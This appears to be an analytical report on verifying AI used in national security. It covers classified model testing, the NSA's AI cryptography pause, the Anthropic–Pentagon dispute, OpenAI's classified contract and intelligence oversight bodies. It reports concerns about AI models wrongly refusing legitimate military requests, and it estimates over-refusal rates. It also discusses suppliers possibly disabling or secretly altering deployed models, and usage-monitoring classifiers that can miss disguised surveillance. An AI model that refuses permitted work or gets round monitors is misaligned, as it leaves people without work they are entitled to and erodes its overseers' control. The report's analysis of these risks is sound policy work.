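A company whose model fails a classified test may be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous or the test is faulty. The answer key might contain a mistake, or a marker might treat textbook physics as weapons design. A company whose model passes is equally unable to tell whether the result is correct, but has no reason to challenge it. Companies will therefore tend to challenge errors that make a model look dangerous and leave alone those that make it look safe, although the second kind is worse for everyone else.

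The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, because they already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. These assessors would be more independent than an auditor paid by the company, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to criticise the NSA's test.

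Such assessors could check the test by submitting models whose abilities they already know. Cleared scientists could fine-tune one copy of a model on nuclear weapons information and give it to the testers alongside an unmodified copy, without labels. A good test would flag only the fine-tuned copy. The assessors would need to repeat this many times, since a test that misses a quarter of dangerous models would still catch ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Each fine-tuned copy would itself be a nuclear secret. Using invented facts about a fictional device would be safer and would allow the assessors to publish the results. It would show whether the testers can extract concealed knowledge from a model, but not whether their nuclear questions were the right ones.

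Two cleared laboratories could also write separate sets of questions and run them on the same models. If the results differed widely, at least one set would be faulty. Similar results would be weaker evidence that both sets were sound, because people with the same training may overlook the same things.

A prover can use a cryptographic commitment to fix its model without revealing it, and a verifier can fix its test the same way. Before receiving a model, the agency would publish a short string computed from its questions, answers and pass mark. A cleared judge could later confirm that the agency had not changed any of them to get the result it wanted. Companies have reason to want this protection. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic because President Trump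 had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A company in that position could reasonably suspect that a failed test was a reprisal.

An agency could publish more than a verdict without revealing any questions. It could report the number of questions, how often its graders disagreed, how accurately the test measured models with known abilities, and how human experts scored. It would have to leave out some detail, since a breakdown by topic might show which topics matter most to a weapons designer.

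### Cryptography findings that became sensitive

The nuclear tests concern knowledge that was secret before the models existed. In 2026, commercial laboratories found that their models could produce new knowledge that governments wanted to keep secret. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice, and the models were becoming good at mathematics.

At first Anthropic published such results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Later findings concerned cryptography in use, and AI companies took them to the government instead of publishing them. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their work was advancing much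 faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, two people told Reuters (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei also reports a request but found it unclear whether every company complied. The NSA was considering further rules, including requiring security clearances for sensitive work and seeing significant findings first. On 8 December the agency denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying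 threats*).

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, to the first half of 2027.

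The statement did not announce a pause, and it cited an argument against one by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, since defenders need time to repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause might only let an adversary make the discovery first. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument is strongest for weaknesses that rivals are likely to find soon anyway. If a discovery depends on a model or an amount of computing power that few others have, a pause could give defenders some time.

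Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, notes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that engineers need capable models to find vulnerable systems and design replacements. Anthropic's new safeguards apply to all customers, and the company concedes that they may block some legitimate research, though it expects them to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models. Grubbs fears that the NSA could stifle independent research in the name of safety. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it would gain from seeing new attacks before anyone else.

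These events mean that a model's sensitivity can rise after training. An outside evaluator might get full access to a model under ordinary commercial terms and discover months later that the model can attack encryption in use. The evaluator's records might then contain results that a government wants to classify. Access agreements would need procedures for tightening security partway through and deciding who may keep the records.

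A pause on this research would be difficult to verify. Reuters could not establish how anyone would enforce the proposed rules or which agency would police them. A company can show an inspector that it has closed a project, but an employee can still ask a model a mathematical question, and the computers doing the work look the same from outside as those serving customers. Records of computing use could reveal a very large attempt to break encryption, but they would be much less likely to reveal a small experiment that happened to find a new weakness.

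## A commercial model on classified military networks: Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the military runs a commercial model on a classified network, the company that built the model may want to know whether the military is obeying the company's conditions of use. The military is then the prover and the company is the verifier. As long as the military only runs the model, the secrets at risk are in what officers type, the documents they attach and what they do with the answers. If the company could read all of this, it could check its rules much more easily, but it would also learn a good deal about the country's military plans.

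Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, fell out over such conditions in early 2026. The lawsuits that followed put on record what a supplier can see and control once its model is on a classified network.

### The deployment and the two refused uses

The Pentagon began working with Anthropic in 2024 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits. Anthropic built special "Claude Gov" models to work with classified material that ordinary versions of Claude might refuse to handle, and the military used them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations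 among the uses.

The models came with a usage policy, contract terms on what customers may do. The government version prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. By Anthropic's account, the Department raised no objection until September 2025, during negotiations over another military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department then asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept those two prohibitions but offered to loosen its other restrictions.

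Amodei argued that limiting Claude to lawful uses would not prevent mass surveillance. The government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought current models were not dependable enough to power them, although such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

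The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. These statements didn't settle the dispute, because the data purchases that worried Amodei are legal. The Department also objected to a supplier setting any limits beyond the law.

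### How the talks broke down

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Later that month the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court record on Claude's part in the capture. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Press reports in the record say that Anthropic had raised concerns about the Maduro operation with the software company Palantir. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

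Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's term. If it refused, the Department would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to commandeer Claude. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it, and refused on 26 February.

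The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the continuing talks, saying "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice later that day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the notice's wording was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts.

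### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a power specific to the Department. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the designation under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Congress allows only that court to review decisions under section 4713.

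Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin read section 3252 as aimed at dangers such as sabotage or malicious modification, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process. The judgment cancelled the designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, and several agencies' measures against the company, but left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

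On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Under section 4713, a supply chain risk is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on three facts:

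- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude.
- Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation that was already under way.

Because the two laws define the risk differently, both courts could be right about the designations. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their free speech findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin was also judging a wider set of measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which looks more like punishment than a purchasing decision.

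Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", that the law covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

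The section 4713 designation remains in force, so neither the Department nor its contractors may use Claude in the Department's work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

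### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once the Department has deployed it. According to sworn declarations quoted in Anthropic's brief, the company has no "direct visibility" into how the military uses the model. It cannot operate or read any classifiers, probes or other tools that monitor the model as it runs, and it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

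The declarations also say that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model without the Department's approval. Anthropic engineers with security clearances may work on the model only with the Department's permission and under its supervision. They add that staff cannot log into a military system to disable the model, and that there is "no back door or remote kill switch". Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, went further in a filing quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), writing that the company could not disable Claude or alter its behaviour "before or during ongoing operations".

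Michael disagreed, writing in an internal memo that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" and might disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war. In a later declaration, he listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic replied that the memo identified no attempt to disrupt an operation, and that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms to stay in the supply chain.

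Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing itself as powerless, but neither court's decision depended on the company having a hidden way to control Claude after deployment. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two restrictions once the model was deployed. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and that the Department will need new versions because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic concedes in its brief that it can influence how the models work before deployment. Ramasamy's statement is therefore convincing about a model already in service, but too broad if it also covers later versions.

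If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain requests, Claude would still refuse them on a network that had no outside connection and that Anthropic could not access. The usage policy, by contrast, is a promise by the customer and has no effect on the model's answers. Anthropic says its two disputed restrictions were contractual. The refusals cited by the D.C. Circuit came from restrictions built into Claude, so deleting two clauses from a contract would not necessarily have prevented them.

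### The Pentagon's case

The Department's strongest argument is about reliability in an emergency. An officer who depends on a model during an operation can't stop to negotiate with its supplier, and an unexpected refusal could get people killed. The appeals court majority called it "deeply sobering" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even if no one at Anthropic is hostile, a model trained to weigh harms could wrongly refuse a legitimate request without the company expecting it.

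Testing before deployment reduces this risk. The government tests each model in several stages before approving it, and Anthropic says it can examine any aspect of the model's behaviour. But the Department, like a weapons inspector, has to prove an absence. If a model wrongly refused one legitimate request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no refusals. The testers would need about 30,000 requests without a refusal to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, and only if those requests resembled the ones made in a real war. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

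Letting the supplier monitor how its model is used would create a different risk, because records of what officers ask could reveal which country they are studying, which targets they have chosen and what they don't know. Foreign spies would have a reason to infiltrate the company, as the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. The Department raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals as a concern. Anthropic replied that many leading AI companies also employ them. That is a fair objection to singling out Anthropic, but it doesn't justify giving the records to any of these companies.

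The dispute is also about who has authority over military decisions. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no such control over a software company. The appeals court majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also proposed contract language stating that it had no veto over operations.

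The Department's conduct fits this argument about authority better than it fits a fear of sabotage. It kept Claude in military use for up to six months and continued negotiating after Hegseth signed the determination. In the California case, the government said it would not have taken the measures if Anthropic had accepted its contract term. Accepting the term would not have changed Claude's weights, Anthropic's staff or the company's ability to train the next version. However, Michael also objected to Claude's training. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* quotes his complaint that Claude has a "different policy preference" built in.

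### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Trump's order against Anthropic. The Department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI says it still has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract and explains how the company expects to enforce it.

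| | Claude on classified networks, according to Anthropic | OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Inside a secure government system, through a partner's platform | In the cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
| Filters during use | Anthropic cannot operate or read any | OpenAI runs and updates its own |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers, if the Department admits them | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
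| If the military breaks the rules | No technical means of enforcement | OpenAI could end the contract |

If OpenAI's account is accurate, OpenAI has more control over a running model than Anthropic ever had. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, including classifiers that it can update and that could block a request in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. On that reading, OpenAI's arrangement seems at least as risky as Anthropic's. The Department accepted it anyway, which suggests that it objected mainly to Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

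OpenAI says its arrangement will let it "independently verify" that the military stays within the red lines. This is plausible for some violations. If an analyst asks a model to compile a file on every person who attended a protest in Ohio, a classifier can detect the problem from the request. But an analyst could also ask the model to match two lists of anonymous phone numbers, and the lists might not show that the phones belong to Americans. The classifier checks the text that enters and leaves the model, which may not show where the data came from or what happens to the answer.

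The contract's wording makes compliance harder to verify. Under amended language that OpenAI published on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had identified. But it is easier to tell from a log what someone did with the model than what they intended. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That commitment is easier to check, at least where OpenAI can see which organisation each account belongs to.

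OpenAI relies partly on cloud-only deployment to keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such a weapon would need the model on board. That would be true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon that stayed connected could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre, and a classifier checking those instructions might not be able to detect whether a person had approved them. The contract prohibits independent direction of autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI says that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed. However, the published wording gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023), not for the general reference to Department policy.

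Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps, depending on what the Department lets them see. An engineer working beside the analysts might learn where the lists of phone numbers came from. OpenAI does not specify which records its staff may read or what they should do if they find a violation. The rules on classified information would also limit whom they could tell. An engineer might be able to tell uncleared executives only that the military had broken a major contract, not how, and the executives would have to decide on that basis whether to end it.

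In February, Elon Musk's company xAI also signed an agreement for classified systems and accepted the government's terms, according to an article on longform.social. Until then, Claude had been the only model cleared for those systems. The arrival of other suppliers weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, and it means the military has less to lose if any one company leaves.

### A rule that the supplier cannot check

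Anthropic's evidence that it had no veto also shows that it could not check whether the military followed Anthropic's rules. If the military had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would have had to learn of it from a contractor, a journalist or a leaker. Anthropic reportedly questioned Palantir, as a verifier does when it cannot inspect anything itself. Michael treated this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and a supplier that expects such a response will be slower to ask.

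OpenAI's remedy of ending the contract has a similar weakness. In the earlier toy calculation, a prover that gains 4 from cheating and loses 1 if caught must face an 80 per cent chance of detection to be deterred. If the military can replace a supplier easily, it may lose only 0.1, and the required chance rises to about 98 per cent. Ending the contract could hurt the supplier far more, since it would lose the revenue and, if Henderson's warning is right, might face a designation of its own. The calculation assumes that the Department would gain from breaking the rule, which it denies.

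An unverified rule can still influence conduct. Military lawyers read contracts, an officer who receives a doubtful order can point to a written prohibition, and a whistleblower or member of Congress can cite it as a definite standard. These effects depend on people inside the government who know about the use and are willing to object, so they are weakest in programmes so secret that few people know about them.

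Anthropic could instead have trained Claude to refuse the two prohibited uses, which would have required no monitoring. This would have fully protected the military's secrets, but it would have come closer to the veto the Pentagon feared. It would also have worked poorly, because the model often cannot tell whether data is about Americans or whether a person will approve a strike. If it refused every doubtful case, it would be of little use in a war.

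The Department also faced a verification problem. Section 4713 allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and Anthropic suggested several, such as restricting Claude only in systems that might involve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. A complete ban is easier to verify than a partial one because any copy of Claude in the Department's work is a violation, so an inspector doesn't need to find out how it is used.

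A less drastic arrangement would keep records of the model's use on the classified network. The system could produce a cryptographic commitment to each day's records, so that any later change could be detected. A government overseer with clearance could examine a random sample and tell the company only whether the military had kept to the agreed uses. The company would learn nothing about operations and could not interrupt them, but it would have to trust the overseer and the completeness of the records. The contract would also need definitions precise enough for the overseer to apply. In the dispute described by the D.C. Circuit, the two sides disagreed about whether the rules covered the operation at all, which complete records would not have settled.

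## National-security exemptions and the oversight of intelligence agencies

An overseer with a security clearance could sample a military's AI records and report only whether it followed the rules. This requires rules to apply and a legal right to see the records. General AI law often provides neither when a state builds or uses AI in secret, because legislators exempt national security. A small number of officials, legislators and judges with access to secrets must then check the agencies, mostly under older laws on surveillance and privacy.

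### What European law leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an intelligence agency or a private contractor. The exclusion extends to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, so an agency could run such a model on a server abroad and read its answers in Brussels without coming under the Act.

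The word "exclusively" matters most when a system has both civilian and security uses. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory passages printed before the articles, deals with these cases. Suppose a firm makes software that matches faces:

- If the firm builds it only for an intelligence agency, the Act does not apply.
- If the firm sells it to the agency and to city police, the firm must comply with the Act, but the agency's own use is still exempt.
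- If the agency buys software made for shops and uses it to look for spies, that use is exempt.
- If the agency lends its software to the police for burglary cases, the Act applies, and the police must make sure that the software complies.

The exemption depends on what a system is used for, which outsiders can rarely see. A regulator who suspected an agency of also using its software for ordinary police work would have to examine how the agency uses it, and the agency could refuse on national-security grounds. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A bomb plot, for example, is both a crime and a threat to the state. The article also argues that the exemption departs from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2020 that EU privacy law applied when a state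 ordered telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exemption.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This wording seems broader than the EU's, since an activity can relate to national security without serving it exclusively. However, the exempted activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Matters of national defence also fall outside the convention, but without this condition.

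The Council of Europe's explanatory report treats systems with both national-security and other uses much as the EU does. The convention covers such a system as far as its purposes are unrelated to national security, and ordinary policing stays covered unless national security is at stake. Even the exempt uses remain subject to the human rights condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the provision a "blanket exemption", which overstates the law but is more accurate about verification, since the convention does not provide for anyone to check whether an agency meets the condition. EU law does not fill this gap. According to a document on EU Monitor, the AI Act will be the main law implementing the convention in the EU, and the Act has its own exclusion.

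### The American rules

The United States wrote separate rules for AI in national-security systems. In October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which came with a published framework that sorted uses of AI by risk.

The framework prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning readers, a rule that would have applied to reports like the one the CIA has since produced without human involvement. A second list named "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty. Agencies could adopt these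 only if they followed minimum practices, including a risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and human oversight. They also had to keep an inventory of such uses, which an inspector could have used as a starting point.

President Trump withdrew all of this on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the two lists or the minimum practices. The memorandum does forbid agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law and would not stop the legal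 purchase of Americans' data that worried Amodei.

The memorandum covers in more detail whether the systems work. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties.

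The government was due to issue more detailed rules by 3 September 2026, in a governance policy for national-security systems and a classified annex. It is not publicly clear whether it has issued either. The policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules set minimum practices for their own category of high-impact AI, so the policy could restore part of what the government withdrew. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but its list of prohibited uses was public.

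In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and the June executive order on AI security as a shift toward caution after the government had left AI companies relatively unrestricted. EPIC sees safeguards being removed. Both readings are defensible because they concern different dangers. The new rules protect the government from faulty models and uncooperative suppliers, while the withdrawn lists also protected people from the government.

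The new memorandum gives no specific role to inspectors general, Congress or the courts. It tells agencies to report waivers, strategies and test methods to officials who work for the president. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a collection of expert comments that includes Horowitz's, notes that testing moves inside the government and that the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful.

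### Overseers who may see secrets

The older checks on intelligence agencies still apply. Inspectors general investigate their own agency or department and report to its head and the legislature. Legislative committees question the agencies in private. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes the committee's remit as covering the policies, spending, administration and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Special courts rule on surveillance in closed hearings, and independent commissions inspect the agencies' files.

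These bodies can see secrets, but they often depend on the agency to explain them. The NSA had told the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that an automated alert list checked phone records only against numbers with a reasonable suspected link to terrorism. In a March 2009 order, since declassified, Judge Reggie Walton noted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met that standard. The NSA explained its inaccurate account by saying that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. That system only compared numbers with a list, and an agency would find it even harder to give a court an accurate account of software that had learned its own criteria from data.

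### What the Dutch overseer found

The Dutch review committee CTIVD checks whether the country's general and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, obey the law. In June 2026 it adopted *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), a report on how the services handle bulk datasets. These are large collections of data, such as airline passenger records, that sometimes run to millions of rows. Most of the people in them are of no interest to the services and never will be. CTIVD took up the subject partly because AI could make such data both more useful and more intrusive.

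CTIVD worked inside the services' computer systems. It read internal policies, requests and approvals, questioned the services in person and in writing, and checked the notifications the law requires them to send it. It then picked a sample of datasets by risk and followed each through the stages of its use, checking the logs of who had used it. Sampling by risk is a good way to find violations, but the results cannot be used to estimate how common violations are across the services.

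CTIVD found several serious problems. Staff had access to restricted datasets that they were not, or were no longer, authorised to see. The services had missed deadlines for reviewing whether to delete some datasets, and had failed to recognise others as bulk datasets, so the legal protections did not apply to them. The datasets were scattered across departments and old computer systems, and no one had central control over them. CTIVD also found that the law itself contained adequate safeguards, that there were no forbidden categories of data in its sample, and that the logs of the datasets it studied showed no irregular use.

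There is reason for some caution about the logs, because CTIVD also wanted it to be easier to establish afterwards who had accessed and used a dataset. A log that shows no misuse is reassuring only if it is complete. CTIVD faced a version of the undeclared-activity problem too, since an inspector with wide access can still miss something the agency has never listed. Staff have to register a new dataset themselves if they suspect it counts as bulk data, and some older military datasets went through other procedures, partly because the MIVD keeps secret work in separate compartments.

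The finding closest to AI concerned data that the services used to support their work rather than directly for intelligence. CTIVD gives improving "models or applications" as an example of such support. Some departments had decided that the rules on bulk data did not cover this use, so they did not restrict access, limit retention or remove unneeded data. CTIVD accepted that the services had reduced the intrusion by letting only a few employees see the data, but it found no legal basis for the exception and ruled the practice unlawful.

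*Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, concludes that the services appear to be training their own AI on citizens' data. This suspicion is reasonable, but CTIVD's wording is vaguer. A "model" could be a simple statistical tool, and improving it could mean testing it on the data without training it.

CTIVD's public report on bulk data included every violation it found, though it described some working methods only in general terms. There is no secret version or annex. CTIVD can't always publish its reports in full. When part of one was secret in November 2025, the Dutch government (2025) sent a classified annex to the lower house's intelligence committee. In response to the bulk-data report, the Dutch government (2026) said in July that the services were building software that would automatically link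 access to a dataset to its authorisation period.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how the intelligence agencies and police use surveillance powers. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report* lists the oversight of AI among the report's main subjects, along with continuing concerns about outdated IT systems for managing intercepted material. Old computers also made the Dutch services' access problems worse. Before the British or Dutch overseer can examine an advanced model, the agency must know where its data is and who can open it.

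### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, argues that AI will weaken this kind of oversight. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks describes opaque models used inside institutions that are already opaque. In most of government, people can demand reasons for a decision, and courts, journalists and voters can judge those reasons. In national security, secrecy prevents most of them from doing this, so a few overseers with security clearances ask on their behalf. But if an analyst acted on the output of a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, the analyst may be unable to fully explain the decision to the overseers. The overseers may then struggle to tell whether it was lawful or competent, and who should answer for it if it was not.

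CTIVD gained access to the services' systems, found violations and told the public, which suggests that secrecy alone does not defeat oversight. We can learn much less from its record about overseeing opaque models. CTIVD examined datasets, approvals and logs, and does not mention testing a model in its account of its methods. It saw no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it studied, but in those cases analysts were looking up specific details, such as who used a phone number, and such searches can be checked without understanding a neural network.

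The unlawful "supporting" use strengthens Deeks's argument. If the services did improve AI models with that data, they did so in work where they had stopped applying the rules. CTIVD would normally learn of a dataset when the minister approved its access restrictions, so it presumably received no such notice of datasets without access restrictions. Training also makes a violation harder to undo. For some bulk data, CTIVD can in effect order destruction by ruling that extending its use is unlawful. If the services had trained a model on the data, someone would have to decide whether to destroy the model as well.

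Even so, an overseer can check compliance with some rules without an explanation of the model's weights. Dutch law forbids the services to process data about people because of their religion. Suppose the AIVD had a model that scored travellers for risk. CTIVD could submit 10,000 pairs of invented records that differed only in a sign of the traveller's religion, and count how often the score changed. This would detect one kind of unlawful behaviour. It would not show whether the high scores were right, because the services may never learn for certain which travellers were spies. Deeks's argument therefore seems stronger about a model's competence than about rules that an overseer can test.

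Deeks has also suggested regulating the riskiest national-security AI in the same way as covert action, which under American law requires the president's written approval and notice to Congress. That would help with undeclared systems, though officials would still have to recognise which systems qualified.

A Canadian review may be a better test of the argument. In *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it was starting to examine AI across national-security and intelligence work. NSIRA has a legal right to "full and timely access to all information" the departments hold. It listed the review as still in progress in December 2025.

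### Skill, money and independence

The overseers are small compared with the agencies they check. IPCO relies for technical advice on a panel of six experts, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether they are a match for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Six people can teach inspectors what to ask, but they could hardly test every model the three agencies use. CTIVD took on many new staff in 2025, according to its annual report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. They add capacity but need time to learn the services' systems.

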